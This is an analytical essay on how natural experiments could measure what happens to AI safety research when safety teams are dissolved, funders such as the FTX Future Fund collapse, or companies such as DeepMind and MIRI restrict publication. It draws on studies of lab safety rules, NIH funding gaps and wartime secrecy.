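The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute looks like a better natural experiment in one respect, since no AI company made the decision. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute at Oxford in 2005, and it did some of the early research on risks from advanced AI. By the institute's own account, its trouble came from the Faculty of Philosophy, which administered it, froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. An administrative dispute is less likely than a company's change of strategy to depend on how the research was going.

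However, the freeze is a better event to use than the closure. Before the closure, staff had more than three years to see that the institute was shrinking, and its AI governance group became an independent organisation in 2021. Comparing 2023 with 2025 would miss most of the effect, because much of the institute had already gone by 2023. But the freeze began in the first year of the pandemic, which also disrupted research.

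If the freeze kept the institute from renewing fixed-term contracts, the end dates of those contracts might provide a natural experiment. A researcher whose contract happened to end in 2021 would have had to leave earlier than a similar colleague whose contract ran until 2023, and both dates were set before the freeze. Comparing the two could show how much a researcher benefited from the extra years at the institute. The institute had a few dozen staff at most, so the estimate would be rough. The comparison also couldn't show any effect on the safety of models, because the institute didn't release any.

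### Comparing people inside one organisation

The best way to deal with bundled changes is to compare people in the same organisation whom the event affected to different degrees. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) does this with chemists at the University of California to test whether strict safety rules slow down research.

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the university's Los Angeles campus (UCLA), was moving a highly flammable liquid with a syringe when the plunger came out and the liquid caught fire. She wasn't wearing a protective coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. UCLA responded with far more safety training and increased inspections from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 4,500 in 2012. Prosecutors charged the university and the head of the laboratory, and a 2012 settlement extended the stricter practices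 to every campus.

The investigators compared 512 "wet" labs, which handle chemicals and biological materials, with 80 "dry" labs at the same university, which do theory and computer modelling. The new rules barely affected the dry labs, but most of what happened to the university as a whole affected both groups. The investigators didn't compare California's chemists with chemists elsewhere because the accident had alarmed chemistry departments across the country, and because other things were changing in California, including the university's finances after the 2008 financial crisis. Chemistry PhD students sorted the labs into the two groups, and the investigators left out the lab where the accident happened. They used difference-in-differences on each lab's papers from 2004 to 2017.

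They also made a narrower comparison among 42 wet labs at UCLA, between the eight that had used dangerous chemicals most before the accident and the other 34. In the results below, an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Comparison | Papers counted | Change per lab per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet and dry labs, whole university | All | −0.28 | 0.49 |
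| Wet and dry labs, UCLA only | All | −0.002 | 1.05 |
| High-hazard and other wet labs, UCLA | All in a chemistry database | −0.31 | 0.78 |
| High-hazard and other wet labs, UCLA | Referring to dangerous chemicals | −1.17 | 0.49 |
| High-hazard and other wet labs, UCLA | Referring to flammable chemicals | −0.97 | 0.48 |

The fall of 0.28 papers is about 3% of what the wet labs would otherwise have published. Galasso and colleagues conclude that the results don't support the common belief that safety rules are a heavy burden on research. That is fair, but the 95% range runs from a loss of about 14% to a gain of about 8%, which includes the losses of 5 to 8% that Azoulay and colleagues found after the deaths of star scientists. The year-by-year estimates show no difference in trends before the accident, then a slight dip from 2012 to 2015 and a recovery, though the dip could be chance.

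The narrower comparison is more interesting for studying a safety team, because the high-hazard labs changed what they did without clearly publishing less. They used fewer flammable chemicals and avoided dangerous compounds that nobody at UCLA had used before. Their most hazardous papers also became more like their own earlier work. The evidence comes from only eight labs, though. The paper's text and table report different significance levels for the two declines, but the estimates and standard errors imply that both are significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Standard errors also tend to be too small when one group has so few labs.

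Even with this design, Galasso and colleagues can only estimate the combined effect of two changes that followed the accident. The heads of wet labs faced new rules, and they also became more afraid of going to prison or losing their reputations. The effects of these changes can't be separated because both began at about the same time and mainly affected wet labs. Comparing people inside an organisation removes the effects of changes they share, but it can't separate changes that affect only one group at the same time.

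### What a copy at an AI company would need

The planned listing affected everyone at OpenAI, so comparing Preparedness staff with other employees would remove much of its effect. Heidecke's department covered both alignment and the Preparedness tests, so comparing Preparedness staff with alignment researchers in his department would also remove much of the effect of his exit and the merger with research. The hack's effect is the hardest to remove, because the hack presumably changed the cybersecurity testers' work more than anyone else's. An investigator could leave those testers out and compare only the biological-risk testers with the alignment researchers. If the two groups' work changed differently after July 2026, splitting the team would be a more plausible reason. But the hack may also have created extra work for alignment researchers, which would make the biological-risk testers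 look as if they had fallen behind.

The investigator would need a staff list showing each person's team, manager and projects before anyone knew about the reorganisation. Counting only papers would be a poor measure, since much of a risk tester's work never results in a paper. Better measures would be the tests each person designed or ran, how often those tests changed a release, and how much time the person spent on other work. Only the company has this information, and a company accused of neglecting safety has a reason not to share it.

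Small samples are another obstacle. The California study had 592 labs and 14 years of records. If Google allowed it, a study could compare the 90 people it moved with 90 safety researchers who stayed at DeepMind. If their output varied as much relative to its average as the chemists' did, and the records also covered 14 years, the 95% range would extend roughly 13% on either side of the estimate. For the seven members of Mission Alignment and 90 comparison researchers, it would extend about 35% on either side. Real studies would be less precise, because none of these teams has close to 14 years of records.

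There is also more interference than in California. Members of a dissolved safety team often join the teams that an investigator would use for comparison, whereas chemists didn't respond to the new rules by moving into the dry labs. A comparison between employees also subtracts any change shared by everyone at the company, such as greater caution after a hack or greater fear after colleagues lose their jobs. The design is therefore suited to finding out how a team helped its members, and much less suited to finding out whether the whole company became safer.

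It might still provide some evidence about the models. A system card covers many dangers, and a team such as Preparedness was responsible for only some of them. An investigator could compare how testing for biological risks changed after the split with how testing changed for problems the team had never handled, such as sycophancy. Both sets of tests would cover the same models and appear in the same documents. Cyber risk would be a bad choice for this comparison because Astra's rating gave OpenAI a separate reason to test for it more.

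### Does it help that OpenAI keeps doing this?

Someone might reply that OpenAI has now broken up several safety teams, and that the other changes happening at the time were different in each case. Averaging over the cases should then cancel out the effects of those changes and leave the effect of losing a team.

Averaging over several dissolutions would work if the other changes were unrelated to the dissolutions and as likely to help safety research as to harm it. But every team also lost its leader. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and so did Brundage. Joshua Achiam stopped leading Mission Alignment and took a new title, and Scandinaro stopped leading Preparedness to work on a new topic. The average would therefore include the effect of losing a leader, however many cases the investigator added. It would also include the effect of any general decline in the company's interest in safety,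 if that was why OpenAI kept breaking up the teams.

The cases are also too close together. They came 5, 16 and 5 months apart, while the losses after the deaths of star scientists took three or four years to become clear. Suppose the end of Superalignment led OpenAI to publish 2 fewer safety papers in the first year, 4 fewer in the second and 6 fewer in the third, and the later dissolutions had no effect. An investigator who compared the year before Mission Alignment ended with the year after would still find a drop of 2 papers, and would attribute it to the wrong event. Employees may also have learned to expect reorganisations, and some may have been through more than one.

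There is also no agreed list of dissolved teams to average over. TNW counts three dissolved safety structures and leaves out Mission Alignment. Including it would mean averaging a large research programme with a team of seven people who may have worked on communications. Leike left OpenAI as Superalignment ended, while Achiam stayed on after Mission Alignment ended and had left by August 2026, according to ETV Bharat. But the two teams were too different for a comparison of the first few months after each event to show how much a leader's exit adds to the effect of a dissolution.

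Pooling makes more sense for individual researchers than for the company. For each dissolution, the investigator would compare the team's members with colleagues in teams that survived, then combine the results. This could show what usually happens to people's work after their safety team is dissolved. Including teams that didn't work on safety would help. UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team* reports that OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020, brought it back in 2024 and has since disbanded it again, moving the researchers into its core research group, which OpenAI says will speed up robotics. If roboticists mostly keep working on robots after losing their team, while safety researchers move to other subjects after losing theirs, reorganisation alone would be a poor explanation for the safety researchers' change of subject.

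## What could be learned when a funder withdraws?

A funder can go bankrupt for reasons unrelated to the research it pays for, whereas a company that breaks up a safety team usually has an opinion about the team's work. A bankruptcy also affects many grantees at once, so an investigator can compare those that depended heavily on the funder with those that depended on it much less.

The best example in AI safety is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. FTX's philanthropic arm included the Future Fund, which had launched that February to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. The fund's staff announced the same day that they had resigned and that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments. Prosecutors accused FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried,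 of using customers' money to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury later convicted him. The collapse did not depend on how the grantees' research was going, and few of them could have predicted it.

### What FTX paid for

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reports 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for artificial intelligence worth $20 million. The $20 million is only a rough figure for AI safety funding, because it leaves out the fund's last four months and some safety money may have gone through other categories. For example, the fund gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which passes money on to other projects.

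A few grantees received most of the money. Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, got $5 million, a quarter of the AI total if the fund counted that grant as AI. One researcher got $37,500 to work on AI safety. Across all subjects, 119 of the 262 grants were below $50,000, and together they came to $2 million. An average across grantees would so mostly describe people with small grants, unless it were weighted by money, in which case it would mostly describe a few organisations.

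FTX also bought $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2021, 25 times the Future Fund's AI total. By May 2024, the people running FTX's bankruptcy had sold about two-thirds of those shares for $884 million, according to a New York Times article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). Anthropic kept the money it had raised, so an investigator shouldn't treat it as a grantee that lost its funder.

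### Unpaid grants, repaid grants and new funders

There seems to be no public list of the unpaid grants. According to ABI's summary, at least 20 researchers at top universities had grants of more than $100,000 each, and university-linked projects received over $13 million in total. Some researchers never got the money they expected, and others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to.

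After going bankrupt, FTX could demand back money that it had already paid. *FTX Examiner Report*, posted by Molly for the legal team of Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in this area, quotes a court-appointed examiner who found that FTX had made over 1,200 charitable donations of all kinds. The company's new management had recovered about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing them. Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several projects in the same community, repaid $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022 (Civil Society, *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate*). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports safety researchers, also returned all its FTX money (*BERI returns all FTX funds*).

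Other grantees waited a long time to find out whether they would have to return their money. In October 2023, FTX's management was still asking about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, as PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports. Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters. The deadline for suing grantees did not pass until November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

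An investigator should therefore separate grantees into three groups: those who were never paid, those who repaid the money, and those who kept it. A grantee who had to repay a grant after spending it on salaries may have been worse off than one who was never paid.

Some of the lost money was replaced. Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees in areas such as AI risk who hadn't been paid, or who wanted to set money aside to return it, and offered to forward their applications to other donors. But it paused most of its own new commitments in these areas, hoping to resume within about a month, and warned that it would have to be more selective with everyone, partly because its own assets had lost value.

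### When the funder chooses to leave

Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, withdrew from some areas by choice in June 2024. These areas made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures said the decision didn't reflect the value of the work, and that its leaders were trying to oversee too many things. If that were the only reason, the withdrawal could be nearly as useful to an investigator as a bankruptcy.

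But Dustin Moskovitz, who runs the foundation with his wife Cari Tuna, gave other reasons in a forum discussion, *An update from Good Ventures*. He found it harder to spend energy on areas he wasn't convinced about, such as insect welfare, as opposed to the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. He also worried that research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems matter morally, leads people to think the danger from AI depends on machines becoming conscious. He later withdrew part of that comment because he thought readers had misunderstood it.

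If Moskovitz had doubts about an area, other donors may have shared them, and the area might have lost money even if he had stayed. His exit could also discourage other donors, who may take it as a negative judgment of the work. A later decline would combine the effects of the lost money, the doubts and the signal sent by his exit, which would be hard to separate.

In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, says he stopped working on a grant-making programme largely because Open Philanthropy cut its funding for everything Lightcone did except the forum. He had the strong impression that Open Philanthropy's staff thought the programme was a waste of time. If such a project later achieves little, the cause could be the funding cut or the weakness the funder saw.

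Good Ventures' exit was also partial and, in one area, temporary. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures ...*, a contributor says that the research organisation Rethink Priorities lost funding for its work on invertebrates and wild animals, but that another funder had agreed to support the insect work through 2026. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to fund research on digital minds again.

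### Comparing grantees by how much they depended on the fund

An exposure design compares grantees that an event hit to different degrees. Let s be the share of a grantee's income that came from the failed funder before it collapsed. The model for grantee i in year t is

output(i, t) = a(i) + d(t) + β × s(i) × after(t) + error

where a(i) covers everything permanent about the grantee, d(t) covers changes that affect all grantees equally in a given year, and after(t) is 1 after the collapse and 0 before it. β is the effect on a grantee that got all its income from the funder, relative to one that got none. Estimating a separate β for each year turns this into an event study.

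For example, suppose organisation A got 60% of its income from the Future Fund and organisation B got 10%. Both published 10 papers a year before the collapse. Afterwards, A published 8 a year and B published 11. A's change is 3 papers worse than B's, and their exposure differs by 0.5, so β is −3 ÷ 0.5 = −6. Under the model, an organisation with no Future Fund money would have gained 1.6 papers a year, and the collapse reduced A's output by 3.6 papers a year and B's by 0.6. Subtracting B's change from A's would have put A's loss at only 3, because the collapse affected B too.

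This calculation assumes that each extra 10 percentage points of dependence adds the same damage. That is doubtful, since an organisation might absorb a 10% cut but close after losing 60% of its income. Estimating the effect separately for grantees with low, medium and high dependence would help.

A bigger problem is that the Future Fund operated for less than nine months, so s can only be calculated for 2022, when the fund's grants raised grantees' incomes. An organisation with $1 million a year that received another $1 million from the fund would have an exposure of 50%, but the collapse would only return it to its 2021 income. β would then measure the effect of losing a brief windfall, which may be very different from the effect of losing a funder that had supported the organisation for a decade.

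### Measuring exposure by past work

Exposure can also be measured as a share of past work instead of income. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the study of Project Glasswing, measures each outside researcher's exposure to the new competition as the share of their 2024 discoveries that were in the code of the 13 organisations with the AI model.

The study followed 7,237 outside researchers from January 2025 to September 2026. On average, 14% of their 2024 discoveries were in the affected code. Compared with a researcher who had not worked on that code, one who had worked only on it found 57% fewer vulnerabilities there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of most other vendors. The 57% estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range from about 7% to 80%.

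The study measures exposure a year before it starts counting discoveries because people who have an unusually good year tend to do less well in the next one. Without the gap, some of this ordinary decline would look like an effect of the AI model. Even with the gap, the exposed researchers' discoveries in the affected code seem to have been falling during 2025, so the 57% may partly reflect that trend. An investigator can't leave a similar gap for the Future Fund, because it made no grants before 2022.

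The Glasswing study's 7,237 researchers also make it look more informative than it is. Their exposure came from a limited number of vendors, so they don't provide that many independent tests. The FTX collapse involved only one funder, and anything else that hit its grantees especially hard after November 2022 would look like an effect of losing money. The scandal itself could easily have hurt them, since many belonged to the effective altruism movement that FTX had supported, and other donors may have become wary of them.

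### Who depended on FTX?

To calculate s, an investigator needs each grantee's total income and the amount that came from the fund. Published accounts can supply the total for many charities, but not for individuals. *FTX grants*, a machine-readable list, gives recipients, amounts and dates, but the dates need checking. The entries for Ought and two other grantees are dated 27 July 2022, although Beckstead and colleagues had already described those grants on 1 July. The list therefore can't establish who had been promised or paid money by a particular date.

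Another approach is to look at which funders researchers thank in their papers. The count of safety papers at three machine-learning conferences also included a full-text search of about 2,300 of them. Researchers credited Open Philanthropy in 120 of these papers, or about 5%. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

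These acknowledgements are a poor measure of dependence because they don't give amounts and may omit grants that paid for an organisation's rent or training programme. Papers might credit Future Fund money granted through Longview only to Longview. Grantees who published nothing don't appear at all, and the collapse may have hurt them most.

Authors also had a reason not to credit FTX after the scandal. If half of them left it out, the number of papers crediting FTX would halve even if the fund had supported just as many. Counting only papers from before the collapse would avoid this, but few projects could have gone from a first grant to a finished paper in under nine months.

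### Replacement money

If other donors replaced 70% of what a grantee lost, any fall in its output would reflect the loss of the remaining 30%. An investigator can allow for this by running the exposure equation twice, once for output and once for total income:

papers lost per dollar lost = effect of exposure on papers ÷ effect of exposure on income

Suppose complete dependence on FTX lowered a grantee's annual income by $200,000, after counting replacement funding, and its annual output by half a paper. The estimated effect of funding would be 2.5 papers per $1 million. This estimate is valid only if the collapse affected output solely through income. If grantees also wrote less because they spent time with lawyers or feared having to repay a grant, the estimate would be too high.

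Replacement funding can also harm the comparison group. Suppose FTX's grantees lose $10 million, and another funder gives them $5 million that it would otherwise have given to its own grantees. Both groups are $5 million worse off. If the groups are equally large and equally affected by the loss, difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero, although the field has lost $10 million. Open Philanthropy's warning that it would be more selective makes this a serious possibility. Comparing FTX's grantees with researchers who had never relied on either funder would reduce the problem, but those researchers may have little in common with FTX's grantees.

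### Riskier grantees

The Future Fund looked for people whom other funders might miss. It recruited over 100 "regrantors", outsiders who could recommend how to spend part of its money, and they were responsible for 60 of its 76 AI grants. Beckstead and colleagues say most regrants went to opportunities the fund wouldn't otherwise have known about. More than 30 regrants paid for people to develop their skills or change careers. Newcomers are probably more likely than established researchers to give up even if their funding continues, so comparing them with Open Philanthropy's long-standing grantees would exaggerate the effect of the collapse.

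A better comparison would be between Future Fund grantees who had received all their money before 11 November and those who were still waiting for theirs. The fund had approved both groups, and whether a grantee had been paid in full might depend on little more than when the paperwork arrived. The paid group could still have faced demands for repayment, which would make the two groups' experiences more alike and the estimated effect smaller.

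The fund may also have left records of a real experiment. Beckstead and colleagues mention that they partly randomised which outsiders received a budget to make grants and which could only recommend them. The people known to each group should have been equally promising on average, but those who knew someone with a budget may have received more FTX money. With the list of assignments, an investigator could use that difference to estimate the effect of receiving a grant, and perhaps the effect of losing one.

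### ChatGPT and closures

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy. The three-conference count has 48 safety papers for 2022 and 370 for 2024, so a simple before-and-after comparison might suggest that losing FTX was good for safety research. The term d(t) removes any boost that all grantees shared equally, but not one that mainly helped people working on language models, if FTX had funded more or fewer of them than other donors had. Using a separate d(t) for each topic solves this, because interpretability researchers who depended on FTX are then compared only with other interpretability researchers.

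Grantees that close can also disappear from the data. If ten organisations publish four papers each and three of them close, the survivors may average four, but the average for the original ten has fallen to 2.8. The closed organisations should stay in the data with zero papers, as the Glasswing study kept researchers in its data for months when they found nothing. The investigator also needs to follow the individual staff, as with a dissolved team.

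### What late grants did to medical researchers

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) followed individuals after a much smaller shock. The NIH's most common research grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years, after which a laboratory can apply to renew it. Even when the NIH approves the renewal, the money sometimes arrives late. Between 2005 and 2018, more than 20% of successful renewals had a funding gap of over 30 days.

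The investigators used difference-in-differences to compare people in laboratories whose funding was late with people in laboratories whose funding arrived on time. All the laboratories eventually got their renewals, so the results don't mix the effects of a late grant with those of a rejected one. The main results changed little when the investigators controlled for how many times each laboratory resubmitted its application. They also linked university payment records to tax, census and publication records, so they could see what happened to people who left.

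| Group | Effect of a gap of more than 30 days |
|---|---|
| Everyone in laboratories with one R01 | 3 percentage points more likely to have no US job (up about 40%) |
| Graduate students and postdocs in those laboratories | 6.1 points more likely to have no US job (up about 60%) |
| Faculty in those laboratories | No effect found on employment |
| People in those laboratories who kept working in the US | Earnings 20% lower |
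| People in laboratories with several R01s | No effect on employment or earnings |

About half of the people who lost US employment because of the funding gaps seem to have left the country, and most of them published less. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Tham and colleagues think this is because laboratories struggle to cover even a short gap. One laboratory head told them about a technician who had found another job by the time the money came.

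Laboratories with several grants showed no effect, which suggests that a study of FTX should analyze grantees who had another major funder separately from those who did not. Averaging the two groups could hide a large loss among grantees without another major funder. Counting only senior researchers' papers could also miss most of the damage, since the delays mainly harmed junior staff.

People who lose a grant for AI safety may have better alternatives than a biology postdoc does, including highly paid jobs at AI companies. Their earnings might rise even as they leave safety research, so an investigator would need to record what they work on as well as whether they have a job. The investigator would also need to record when any replacement money arrived. If a grantee waited three months for Open Philanthropy to replace the lost grant, its annual accounts might show no loss of income, although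 its junior researchers had already left.

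## What could be learned when a company restricts publication?

When a company restricts publication, outsiders get its results late or never, but its researchers keep working, whereas researchers who lose their funding may stop. The restriction could therefore show how much the rest of the field depends on what the company publishes, separately from everything else the company does.

Restricting publication also distorts any study that measures research by counting papers. Suppose company A dissolves its safety team and goes from 120 papers a year to 90. Company B does as much research as before but starts delaying its papers, and its count falls from 120 to 60. A difference-in-differences estimate with B as the comparison group is −30 − (−60) = +30, so dissolving the team would appear to have raised A's output by 30 papers a year.

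### Google DeepMind's rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reprints part of the story, the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The story relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Three former scientists said the company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini model look bad.

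ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems because it didn't want to appear hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports that the company held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such restrictions matter for alignment research because finding models' weaknesses is a large part of safety testing.

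DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that the policy had changed, according to ITdaily. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the company also said it was balancing its commitment to research against its competitive interests.

These accounts leave out most of what an investigator would need, including when the rules began, which papers counted as strategic, and whether safety papers were exempt. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other big AI laboratory, so the rules could have begun at any time between then and early 2025. If safety papers were exempt, a study of the alignment researchers who read them would find no effect, even if those researchers depended heavily on DeepMind.

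The papers themselves might help to fill these gaps. An investigator could record how long the newest AI model tested in each paper had been available when the paper appeared. A six-month embargo should increase that time by up to six months, starting when the rule began to delay papers. If the time increased for DeepMind's other papers but not for its safety papers, the safety papers were probably exempt. The method would miss some delays, because researchers waiting for permission to publish can rerun their experiments on newer models.

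### Telling a delay from a loss

A rule that only delays papers causes a sharp but temporary drop in publications. Suppose a group publishes 10 papers a month, and its employer starts holding every new paper for six months. The group publishes nothing for six months and then 10 papers a month again. It publishes 60 papers in the first year instead of 120, although the researchers have done just as much work. The employer is still holding the other 60, which would all appear at once if it dropped the rule.

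Here is how the delay compares with other changes that could follow a new policy, using invented numbers:

| What happens | Papers in first year | Papers in second year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 120 | 120 |
| The company delays every paper by six months | 60 | 120 |
| The company blocks three papers in ten | 84 | 84 |
| The company blocks three in ten and delays the rest | 42 | 84 |
| Three researchers in ten leave or change topic | 84 | 84 |

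An investigator can use the second year's count to distinguish a delay from the other changes, but could still misread the delay when counting by calendar year. If the rule began in October, the six empty months would be split evenly between two calendar years. The counts would be 90, 90 and then 120, which looks like a mild two-year slump.

In a growing field, merely delaying papers leaves a permanent gap in publication rates. Suppose two groups publish at the same rate and double their output every year, and then one starts holding its papers for six months. After the first six months, that group publishes at the rate the other reached half a year earlier, which is 1/√2, or about 71%, of the other's current rate. A difference-in-differences estimate in percentages would show a lasting loss of 29%, even though every paper is eventually published. Counting papers by the date researchers finished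 them would correct this, but outsiders usually can't see that date.

Publication counts alone can't show whether the company blocked papers, researchers left, or researchers changed topic, because the totals would be the same in each case. Tracking individual researchers would help. Those who leave should appear at another employer, those who change topic should publish on something else, and those whose papers the company blocks should stay and publish less. In practice the groups overlap. ITdaily reports that the restrictions were the direct reason some researchers left DeepMind.

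The subjects of the missing papers would be another clue. If DeepMind were blocking unflattering results, its own papers would report fewer flaws in Gemini, while outsiders' papers about Gemini would report as many as before. A general loss of staff probably wouldn't produce that pattern.

### Did DeepMind publish less?

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide the most relevant count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias and security. Of those, 383 had authors at the companies, but dividing credit for joint papers among the authors' institutions reduces the companies' total to 255.

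The count of generative AI papers from Google DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, but it included papers of every kind, not just safety papers. Research on alignment and on testing models was growing quickly across the five companies combined. The fall is therefore poor evidence that DeepMind was publishing less safety research.

The fall came before the Financial Times story, so it fits rules that began soon after the 2023 merger but not rules that began in 2025. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company may have been holding papers back, but also that it was shifting from pure research to developing Gemini, which could mean that researchers were writing fewer papers. If the company had only delayed papers, publication would have recovered later, but the data end too early to show whether it did.

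Microsoft and three of the universities (Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington) also published noticeably fewer papers in 2024. DeepMind's rules did not apply to the universities, and research on language models was not becoming less popular. One possible reason for the drop is that OpenAlex, the database the investigators used, had not yet recorded all the recent papers. That would have lowered DeepMind's count too, so only the part of its fall that exceeds the others' could be due to DeepMind's own actions.

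Companies' share of AI papers was also shrinking long before 2025. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of empirical papers at five AI conferences that had an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. An investigator who compared DeepMind with universities could mistake this older trend for an effect of the embargo. Other AI companies would be a better comparison if they had not tightened their own publication rules.

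### An institute that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, made a more drastic change when it announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) explains that MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

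MIRI's case is better documented than DeepMind's. MIRI announced the policy on 22 November 2018, and its *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy covered its research overall. The review also reports that MIRI had added three research staff since the previous year's fundraiser and planned to hire more, so a fall in its papers after 2018 would not have meant that it was doing less research.

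MIRI started a new research programme in 2017, at about the same time as it began restricting publication. By 2024 it was also moving towards policy and outreach (see the discussion of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*). A count of its technical papers over those years would therefore mix the effect of secrecy with the effects of two changes of direction. MIRI also never promised to release most of the work later, so outsiders can't compare what it found with what others found in the meantime.

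### When war cut scientists off from one another

Evidence from the First World War suggests that losing access to other people's research can do lasting damage. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied what happened when the war divided the scientific world. Using entry stamps in Harvard's library, they found that a German chemistry journal that used to arrive after about 26 days took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. Allied scientists also kept German and Austrian colleagues out of most international conferences until 1926.

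The investigators used prewar citations to measure how much each field in each country had relied on enemy research. For example, 32% of American biochemists' citations to the most important research were to enemy research, mainly from Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The investigators then followed 8,734 scientists from 1905 to 1930 and compared those who had relied heavily on enemy research with those who had relied on research from home.

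After 1914, American biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year in leading journals relative to American biologists. The standard error implies a range of roughly 10% to 55%. Before the war, scientists who relied on enemy research had been improving relative to the others, so an existing decline can't explain the result. Their relative output had not recovered by 1930, although enemy journals were arriving almost on time again by 1927.

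The estimated loss from relying on the top 1% of enemy papers was more than twice as large as the loss from relying on the top 3%. A company could therefore do a lot of harm by withholding only a few papers, if those are the ones everybody would have used.

Iaria and colleagues also checked that scientists had lost access to enemy research and were not just refusing to cite it. Citations to the other side's recent research fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home, but citations to its prewar papers did not fall disproportionately. Because the war disrupted much else, the investigators allowed for changes that affected a whole side or a whole field, and the results held when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons research. But scientists lost conferences and personal contact along with the journals, so the 33% figure does not isolate the effect of late journals.

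### Secret patents in the Second World War

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied a restriction that looks more like an embargo. From July 1940, the US patent office could order inventors to keep their applications secret. It issued over 11,000 such orders, on subjects including radar and synthetic materials, and cancelled nearly all the remaining ones on 30 November 1945. Inventions from 1940 could therefore stay secret for years longer than those from 1945. Secret patents filed in 1940 and 1941 took about two and a half years longer to be published than similar patents.

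Comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading, because the office chose the important patents to keep secret. Secret patents later received about 2.6 more citations on average than similar patents, while the overall average was 4.6. DeepMind's "strategic" papers are presumably above average too, so comparing embargoed papers with ordinary ones could make it look as if an embargo increases a paper's influence.

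Gross avoided the problem by comparing long secrecy with short secrecy. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940, after he adjusted for differences between years and technologies. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. The effect doesn't appear among contractors or in the full sample, which weakens the evidence. However, contractors could ask permission to share their secret inventions, so they may have lost less from secrecy.

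The missing citations were mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and the difference then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but that people did not permanently forget the originals. This is more encouraging than the result for the First World War, perhaps because the patents were all eventually published, while the scientists had lost years of work and contact.

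Secrecy also changed what the inventors themselves did. Firms that received many secrecy orders in a technology became more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Researchers at an AI company who can't publish on one subject may likewise move to another, and a six-month embargo could affect their choice of subject long after it ended.

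### A study of the outsiders

An investigator could use the same approach for DeepMind by comparing outside research groups that had relied heavily on its papers with groups that had not. Many groups probably did rely on them, since Strauss and colleagues credit DeepMind's generative AI papers with 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities combined. They also found surprisingly little joint work between companies and universities, so most academics presumably learn about DeepMind's research by reading it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that AI researchers' engagement with industry-funded papers has grown since 2020, although those papers' share of the total has slipped.

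The investigator could measure each group's reliance on DeepMind by the share of its citations in 2021 and 2022 that went to recent DeepMind papers, counting the most-cited papers separately. The embargo can't have affected these citations because they were made before the merger. As in a study of grantees, the investigator would compare only groups working on the same topic.

The investigator should first check whether the heavy users cited fewer new DeepMind papers after the rules began, while citing its older papers as often as before. If they did not, the embargo barely reduced their access, and the investigator would learn little about how much they needed DeepMind from seeing their output stay the same. If they did, the investigator can then check whether they published less, changed subject or produced the same kind of work later.

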